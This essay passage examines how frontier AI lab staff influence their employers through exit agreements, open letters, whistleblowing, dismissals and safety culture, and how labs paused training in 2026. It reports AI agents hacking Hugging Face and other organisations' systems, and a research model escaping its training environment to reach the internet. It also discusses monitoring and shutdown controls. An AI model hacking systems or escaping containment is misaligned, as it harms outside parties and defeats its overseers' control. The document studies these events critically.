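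Coxon is the clearest case of fear. According to 不懂经's account, he didn't complain about his hours but feared that humans might lose control of the research itself, because the models might soon no longer need people to supply the ideas.

There is less evidence of guilt, partly because people who feel it may not want to admit it. When Sun was asked whether researchers felt guilty or worried about the harm they might cause others, she answered with the reasons they give for building AI anyway. Researchers could give those reasons because they have settled the question or because it still bothers them. Shaya Zarkesh was proud of his work at Anthropic and found it hard to consider that it might have done harm until he had left.

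Exhaustion, fear and guilt call for different remedies. A month's holiday helps someone who is exhausted, but someone who is afraid will probably keep reading about the next model while away. Resigning can relieve guilt, because the person no longer contributes to what they think is wrong. It does less for fear, because the model still gets built. Engels left Google DeepMind and still finds the next five years terrifying. A lab that offers only counselling and extra days off may therefore help its tired employees but do little for those who think it should stop.

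## Secrecy, open letters and the power of staff to change decisions

Staff who think their lab is making a mistake can try to change its decisions before they resign. Their main advantage is that they are hard to replace. Suppose ten of the researchers who know how to pretrain a frontier model threaten to quit over a contract. If they leave, the lab loses months finding replacements, and a rival that hires them gains their expertise. Executives can foresee this, so the ten may get their way without anyone leaving. According to Brookings, lab executives privately agree that their technical staff hold unusual power.

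Most employees have much less of this power, since a lab can replace a sales manager fairly easily. Even a star researcher probably can't stop a release alone, because executives control the budgets. The power may also be temporary. If AI takes over most of the research, as many staff expect, losing staff will hurt the lab less, so anyone who plans to use this power has a reason to do so soon.

A threat to leave also works better if people can afford to leave and are free to explain why they did, but for years OpenAI made both difficult.

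### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the occasional sales where they could turn shares into cash, which mattered because the shares weren't publicly traded.

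Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in *Vox* the following month. Sam Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause allowing OpenAI to cancel vested equity, and that the company had never used it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days, OpenAI released most former staff from the promise and told them it would not cancel their vested shares, so Kokotajlo kept his.

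The clause could deter leavers from criticising OpenAI even though, as Altman pointed out, the company had never used it, because a threat doesn't have to be carried out when nearly everyone obeys it. Someone deciding whether to sign in April 2024 couldn't know how Kokotajlo's case would end. There is no way to count the criticisms that leavers kept to themselves.

One man's refusal and a reporter's documents ended the practice, which internal objections don't seem to have done. They threatened OpenAI's ability to recruit, because a company that pays largely in shares needs recruits to believe that the shares will really be theirs.

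OpenAI also had some control over what current staff could publish. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and said the communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers a later dispute over economic research. After a researcher named Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it means researchers have less freedom than they would at a university.

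By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 of the 30 or so people working on AGI safety at OpenAI left during 2024. He said the departures weren't coordinated, just "people sort of individually giving up". Had the same people threatened to leave together, OpenAI would have had more reason to bargain. OpenAI's leaders did respond when Jan Leike resigned that May and criticised the company publicly. *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (Axios, 2024) quotes Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as writing that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". OpenAI dissolved Leike's team and set up a new safety committee.

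### The "right to warn" letter and whistleblower law

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several signed anonymously. They made four demands of AI companies:

- Companies should not use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks, or take away vested equity as punishment.
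- Staff should have an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- Staff should be free to discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last demand requires the most of a company, because it lets the employee judge whether the other channels have failed. A company would worry that an employee might give up on those channels too soon, or publish details that help a hostile government copy a model.

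Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that the signatories gave few examples of anything going wrong. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. The signatories could answer that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. It is therefore hard to tell from the letter whether they were withholding something serious or had nothing to report.

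OpenAI responded by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial", and it set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. It had already dropped the worst exit terms. The letter had asked for an independent channel, and a company hotline doesn't meet that request because the company still decides what to do about a complaint.

California later turned part of the letter into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers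 a problem may not qualify. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken its trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). All three had been posting about AI's dangers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post Korbak wrote on 11 September, about three weeks before OpenAI fired him, in which he said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

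The three told their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, published on 8 October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face hack. He said elsewhere that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni had been trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable so that people could still check it. He said he had discussed this work with board members and executives, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

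OpenAI, by contrast, had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI has not published its evidence. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the hack. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company denied punishing anyone for speaking out and said it had not abandoned its safety commitments.

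By their own account, Balesni shared edited materials with outsiders and Wang opened the email, so the two sides may disagree mainly about permission and intent. Public criticism alone can't have been the reason for the firings, since hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition about the pace of AI that summer and evidently weren't all fired. But if a company applies its information rules loosely, it can find a breach by almost anyone it wants to remove. The three wrote that OpenAI was still making up its policies for the hack investigation as it went along, which would make a breach even easier to find.

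In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In Aschenbrenner's account, described in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he had written a memo about what he considered terrible security at OpenAI, and the company reprimanded him for sharing it with the board after a major security incident. He said the document he was later fired for leaking contained nothing confidential. OpenAI had not responded to his account more than a week after he gave it, but the account may still be incomplete.

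Even without knowing who was right in October, many remaining staff will talk to outside auditors less if they can't tell which conversation would get them fired. The three therefore asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also wanted it to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and to stop developments that make models harder to monitor. Written rules would require little of OpenAI and would be useful even if all three deserved to be fired.

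### Staff letters from 2018 to early 2026

Employees are safer protesting in large numbers, because a company can dismiss three people more easily than three thousand. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees, and eventually about 4,000, signed a letter asking the company to cancel its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, and promise never to build technology for war. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It kept working with the military in other ways, and the Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven. Google removed the promise about weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

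The most powerful staff letter at any frontier lab supported a chief executive. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter telling the board to resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. They said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

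Platformer argued that most employees preferred a conventional start-up to the cautious lab the board might have tried to restore, partly because their equity could be worth millions. The crisis threatened a planned sale of some of that equity at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Loyalty, pressure from colleagues and anger at a board that had barely explained itself must also have mattered. The staff didn't win alone, since investors and Microsoft wanted Altman back too. But the board could have appointed someone else if the staff hadn't opposed it, because what any new leader needed to run OpenAI was its researchers.

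The board members who left included those most concerned about safety. Kokotajlo said that their removal "sort of sealed the deal" for him. The staff's greatest victory therefore weakened a check on their employer, which is a reason for caution about hopes that lab staff will restrain the companies they work for.

At Google DeepMind, about 200 people, roughly 5% of the lab, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 after reading reports that Google was selling cloud computing and AI to the Israeli military. They asked the company to investigate, cut off military users and create a body to prevent such use in future. *Time* reported in August that, according to staff, they had received no meaningful response. After Google dropped its promise about weapons, about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025. A union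 can keep bargaining after the news moves on, when a letter often loses force. But 300 people were a small part of DeepMind's British workforce, and a union needs wide support before it can make an employer negotiate.

The issue returned in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the same demands. They opposed the use of their models for mass surveillance of Americans and for killing people without human oversight. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon anyway. Altman said the deal respected the same limits, but within days he admitted that OpenAI had rushed it, and the company added clearer wording on surveillance. Customers were also deleting ChatGPT in protest, so the letter was only part of the reason for the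 change.

Anthropic's own staff may have had more influence. In the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) writes that researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash, but she doesn't say how. Dario Amodei had refused the Pentagon's terms himself, so his researchers may only have made it harder for him to compromise later. That could also have helped him in negotiations, since he would have had a good excuse not to give way if he could truthfully say that his best people would quit.

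### The "pacing the frontier" petition

Employees of several rival labs published a petition on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

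The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch and later 1,171, of which 394 came from OpenAI, according to the three dismissed researchers. Wang, one of the three, had coined the term "pacing". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI group, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, and that it didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Some coverage missed the second point. For example, ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the employees wanted the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up.

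The petition makes sense as a response to a race. A lab that slows down alone may only lose its place, but it could accept a rule that also binds its rivals. The petition is poor evidence of staff power, though, because signatories were seeking such a rule and asked nothing of their own employers. An engineer at Anthropic who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went beyond the petition in a comment beside his signature, saying he would also like labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

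Signing took more independence at Meta. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed the idea the same day, arguing that preaching doom and centralising control was the greater danger. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed. Other critics quoted in the article suspected that companies were trying to change the rules because they were losing their lead.

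Two months later, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it was voluntary and left the companies to regulate themselves. The signatories had asked for a way for everyone to slow down together, which a promise that any company can break doesn't provide.

### Did researchers change OpenAI's policies?

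In her October article, Curi argued that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence over OpenAI and other labs, challenging executives and shaping policy. Her main evidence was Brockman's decision not to make a donation and OpenAI's support for two state bills.

Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't donate to candidates). It campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI or a halt to new data centres (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The couple paid the first half. At the end of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million. He said it had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman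 backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Some of the evidence for the researchers' influence comes from leaked internal Slack messages, which Lovely (2026) used in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. In its account of the leak, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm attributes the reversal to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. Messages written at the time are better evidence than later recollections, but whoever leaked them could choose which to pass on.

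Yildirim attributes the decision more broadly to "intense backlash". In June, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT. The campaign objected to this donation and to another $25 million that Brockman gave to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. But 700,000 people are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and Brockman held out for more than three months after the campaign had reached that size. The boycott therefore doesn't explain why he changed his mind in late September. Staff had become much more outspoken that month, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and "distraction" is a word an executive might use about an argument among his own staff. Staff probably did help to change his mind, but he gave up a personal donation, not a company policy, and half the money had already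 gone.

The evidence on the state bills is weaker. After OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints did "not seem in good faith", but OpenAI didn't change its position. In 2026 it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped bring about this change.

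The researchers have an obvious reason to claim credit, but a source close to the White House who disliked the result agreed with them, complaining that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Their claim deserves more weight because people on opposite sides make it. Still, neither side necessarily saw how the executives decided. Researchers may exaggerate their influence out of pride, and an official may blame them because negotiations have gone badly.

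There are at least three other explanations. First, public hostility to AI had grown, and politicians could win votes by promising to control it. Second, the safety incidents of the summer had made it awkward for OpenAI to oppose outside audits. A company spokesperson gave Curi a similar explanation, saying that its positions depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology". Third, OpenAI may have expected regulation whatever it did, in which case it had little to lose by supporting a bill at the last minute. Sources close to the companies told Curi that the firms now preferred to shape the rules instead of simply resisting them.

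These explanations can all be partly true, because staff often decide what an incident means. After the Hugging Face hack, executives could have treated the problem as a badly configured test, but researchers who understood the models publicly called it a sign of something worse, which made the narrower explanation harder to defend. Internal records could help separate the causes. Staff pressure probably mattered little if OpenAI's lobbyists had recommended supporting the bills before researchers complained, but a lot if executives overruled the lobbyists after a week of arguments on Slack.

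### What successful pressure had in common

The number of signatures does not reliably predict whether a letter will succeed. About 5% of the relevant staff signed each of the Maven letter and DeepMind's 2024 letter, and both concerned military work at Google, but only the Maven letter got the company to give up a contract.

| Action | Who supported it | Threat to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
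| Project Maven, 2018 | About 5% of Google | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract end |
| Altman's return, 2023 | Over 90% of OpenAI | Nearly everyone, with jobs promised at Microsoft | The board gave in within days |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | About 5% of the lab | No collective threat | No meaningful response, according to staff |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, 2026 | Several hundred at Google and OpenAI | No collective threat | OpenAI signed a deal, then tightened its wording |
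| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | At most about 9% of OpenAI, and staff elsewhere | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Brockman's donation, 2026 | Unknown | Reported fear of losing staff to Anthropic | He withheld $25 million |

Maven was an easier contract for staff to stop. It was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, though its sales staff hoped for much more, and the company could let it expire. By 2024 Google had a share in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and had just dismissed about 50 employees over protests against it. Staff had seen that they could be fired for objecting, and Google had more to lose by agreeing to their demands.

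Staff have done best when they asked for one decision that a few people could reverse quickly. OpenAI's board could reinstate Altman in an evening, and Brockman only had to decide not to spend his own money. Companies can more easily accept a demand for a new governance body or a culture of openness in principle and then neglect it, because nobody can point to the day they refused. Successful campaigns also had outside help, such as press coverage of Maven and the exit agreements, or Microsoft's job offers.

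None of these letters asked an employer to stop training a model or hold one back, which is what the most worried staff now want. A chief executive could grant such a specific demand in a day, but it could cost the company billions. If it were refused, researchers who quit might find that every rival able to hire them was training a similar model. Signing a letter against the next model would also put OpenAI employees' shares at risk, whereas in November 2023 they could protect their shares by signing.

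## Whether talk of danger changes how the work is organised

Staff letters had never asked a frontier lab to stop training a model, but OpenAI stopped some of its training twice between August and October 2026. Its leaders had talked about the dangers of AI for more than ten years, so they may have been acting on their beliefs, or they may have stopped only because their models had broken out of their test environments. To tell which, it helps to know how a company behaves when it really treats its work as dangerous. Researchers who study older industries call this safety culture, meaning the habits by which an organisation doing dangerous work notices, reports and acts on signs of trouble.

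### How NASA got used to a warning

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records to find out why managers had approved the launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had largely followed the safety rules, although many people assumed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule.

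By then the rules allowed too much. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the seals. Engineers first found such damage after a flight in 1981, studied it and decided it was small enough to accept. When it happened again, they compared it with the earlier damage and saw nothing alarming. After several flights, damage that they would have refused to fly with at the beginning seemed normal to them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone being reckless, because each step is only slightly worse than the last and there are data to support it.

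On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data to do so.

### Four signs of a careful organisation

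In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that could easily have had disasters but hardly ever did, such as air traffic control centres and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The group called these high-reliability organisations. In one story from this research, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day the sailor's commander praised him in front of everyone.

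The research suggests four things to look for at a frontier lab.

| Sign | In other industries | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Slack in the schedule | Air traffic controllers keep planes on the ground when the sky is too busy | A launch date moves when testers need more time |
| Authority to halt | The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing | Someone with no stake in the launch can stop a model quickly |
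| Protected reporting | American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them | Staff can report a danger without risking their jobs |
| Learning from near misses | Investigators study planes that nearly collided | The lab changes its methods after a model nearly escapes |

Other researchers doubt that these habits are enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that they will eventually fail however careful people are. Scott Sagan later found many near misses in the American nuclear arsenal, which had looked very reliable from outside. A lab also makes something new every few months, whereas air traffic controllers do roughly the same job every day with equipment they understand. The four signs are therefore a better guide to how hard a lab is trying than to how safe it is.

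### What happened to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, described the team's job as solving the problem before a dangerous and uncontrollable system arrived. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

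The promise was smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had ten times as much by July 2027, the promised 20 units would be a fifth of the earlier total but only 2% of the later one. That was still a lot of computing power for safety research at the time. OpenAI also made the promise before any serious accident, most likely because some of its leaders believed what they said about superintelligence.

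Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to getting the promised 20%. Some of them said nobody had made clear how to calculate the figure. Leike resigned that month. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm* notes that his only statement at first was "I resigned", and suggests that he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars by explaining himself a few days later. OpenAI soon dropped the exit terms that put those shares at risk.

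OpenAI's safety team needed the same chips as ChatGPT, which was growing quickly. A safety team that has to request chips for each experiment must show that the experiment matters more than serving customers who are already waiting. Leaders can have a good reason to refuse every request, and so break their promise of chips without ever deciding to. OpenAI could have avoided this by setting a monthly allowance and naming the person who could override it.

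Five months later Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left too. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether the labs were on track to be ready in time as a separate question, though he thought the remaining gaps were substantial. If he was right about the leaders, they and their critics largely agreed about the danger in 2024, and the dispute was over how much time and computing power to spend on it.

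### David Robinson on moving from launch to launch

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. If he oversaw the reports throughout that time, there was a launch every three and a half months on average.

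He complained mostly about this pace, writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He thought this method was bound to fail from time to time, and that the failures would grow as the models became more powerful. This part of his argument appears in 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational Chinese retelling that reproduces much of the essay.

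By the same account, Robinson had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping planes in the air or reactors from melting down. He wanted labs to borrow from those industries. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes the essay's call for frontier labs to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person pressing the wrong button can't cause a disaster. He also didn't want anyone to build much stronger models until scientists had found out how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching.

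There is a good case for iterative deployment. Testers can't foresee everything hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, and OpenAI can correct bad medical advice once it knows about it. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators studied every crash and the industry changed its planes and procedures in response. Even the phrase "safety culture" comes from a report on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Robinson's comparison is most convincing for failures that can't be corrected afterwards, such as losing control of a model that can copy itself to other computers.

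He was in a good position to judge the schedule, because the person responsible for a safety report knows how long the testers had before launch. He had also helped to design the system he was criticising. Less than a month before the essay appeared, he was advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency, so he seems to have been trying to improve the reports until shortly before he gave up. Some readers were less impressed. According to 凤凰网, one wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That is a fair request, but Robinson's wealth would not make him wrong that launches are rushed. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* discussed his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein under a headline about whether Robinson was a reliable narrator.

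OpenAI had twice paused training or held back models by the time it told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of danger, each with required safeguards, loosely modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle viruses. If a model became too dangerous for the safeguards Anthropic had, the company promised to pause training until stronger ones were ready. The promise gave Anthropic's safety staff authority to halt training before there was a valuable model to argue about.

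In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. It acted before anyone had been hurt, on the basis of tests that had not proved the danger. This is some of the best evidence that belief in the danger changed how a frontier lab operated.

But Anthropic also loosened the policy several times. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, which it said had posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. About a week before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. Both changes were defensible, since rushing makes tests worse and a skilled employee is very hard to stop. The NASA engineers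 Vaughan studied could also defend each of their decisions, but they didn't publish their exceptions. Anthropic voluntarily reported its late tests, rather like the sailor who reported losing his tool.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made no sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the American government had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments. It reasoned that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. It replaced the promise with public safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models and outside review of some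 of those reports.

Chris Painter of the non-profit METR, who had seen a draft, liked the emphasis on openness but told *Time* that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode", because methods for measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a clear line, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm, which is close to what Vaughan found at NASA.

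The change also moved the burden of proof, as happened on the evening before the *Challenger* launch. Under the old policy, people who wanted to continue had to show that the safeguards were good enough. Under the new one, Anthropic would consider a delay if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant, so people who want to stop have to show both. An alignment researcher with a bad feeling about the next model would find it much harder to make the case for a delay.

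OpenAI had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that year that its adoption of safety measures might depend on what other companies did. Anthropic attracted more criticism because it had made a firmer promise. All three companies now have rules that competition can weaken, as one would expect on the ordinary-company view.

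Anthropic still delayed a pretraining run later in 2026 and brought in outside evaluators, for which even Zarkesh gave it credit. Its leaders were evidently willing to lose some time without a rule requiring it. It's harder to say why, because the delay came after a summer in which Anthropic's own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and 新智元 mentions that the company admitted a configuration error had switched off some of its safeguards.

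### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. The company's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards during development, since a model can do damage before release. OpenAI said it would secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' reasoning and do more alignment research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause covered some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning and was due to last two weeks.

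The Astra result might have been enough for a pause on its own, because OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, but the hack alone would also have been hard to ignore. The two came so close together that nobody outside the company can say which mattered more.

The new protections soon failed. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report. The monitoring system raised an alarm, but nothing shut the model down automatically. In 新智元's retelling of Robinson's essay, people stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

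During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that would require a lab to document its safety measures before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. British law has required them from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An oil company has to persuade a regulator, whereas OpenAI was proposing rules for itself. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new model can behave unexpectedly.

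By 18 November some of these ideas had become company rules. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now ran without live internet access, and that its strongest models constantly tested the barriers. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

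The 35 seconds are a big improvement over hunting for the right switch, but they can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours, because they are counted from the order rather than from the alarm. If most of the delay in September came from people failing to notice the alarm or arguing over whether it was serious, faster machinery would have saved little time. It matters more who may give the order at three in the morning, and what happens to their career if the alarm turns out to be false. On an aircraft carrier, for example, a sailor isn't punished for stopping a landing unnecessarily.

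Authority is clearer at the top of OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, can stop a release. State attorneys general insisted on that power when they approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who once ran OpenAI's alignment work, joined the committee in September 2026. He had written, in a passage Robinson quoted in his essay, that AI's rapid progress carried a real risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near future. That belief gives him a reason to use the committee's power, but a committee that meets occasionally is better able to stop a launch than to stop a runaway training job.

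94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by an American radio station, adds that OpenAI had delayed a model's release over safety concerns. If so, the release schedule was somewhat flexible, at least that autumn.

Protected reporting looks weaker after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company confirmed the dismissals on the day the September pause ended. Faster shutdowns and stricter reviews still depend on people who notice something odd in a training run and dare to report it.

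### Belief, incidents and outside pressure

The order of events gives some idea of what caused each change, though rarely proof.

| Change | What came before it | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 | No serious incident | Belief, but OpenAI didn't deliver the chips |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, September 2023 | No serious incident | Belief, with growing interest from governments |
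| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Worrying test results | Belief, through a rule written in advance |
| Anthropic removes the promise, February 2026 | Faster rivals and little regulation | Competition |
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face hack and the Astra result | An incident and a rule written in advance |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reaches the internet | An incident |
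| OpenAI's November rules | Both incidents, Robinson's essay and public alarm | Incidents, with outside pressure |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining run, 2026 | Break-ins by its own agents and public criticism | Unclear |

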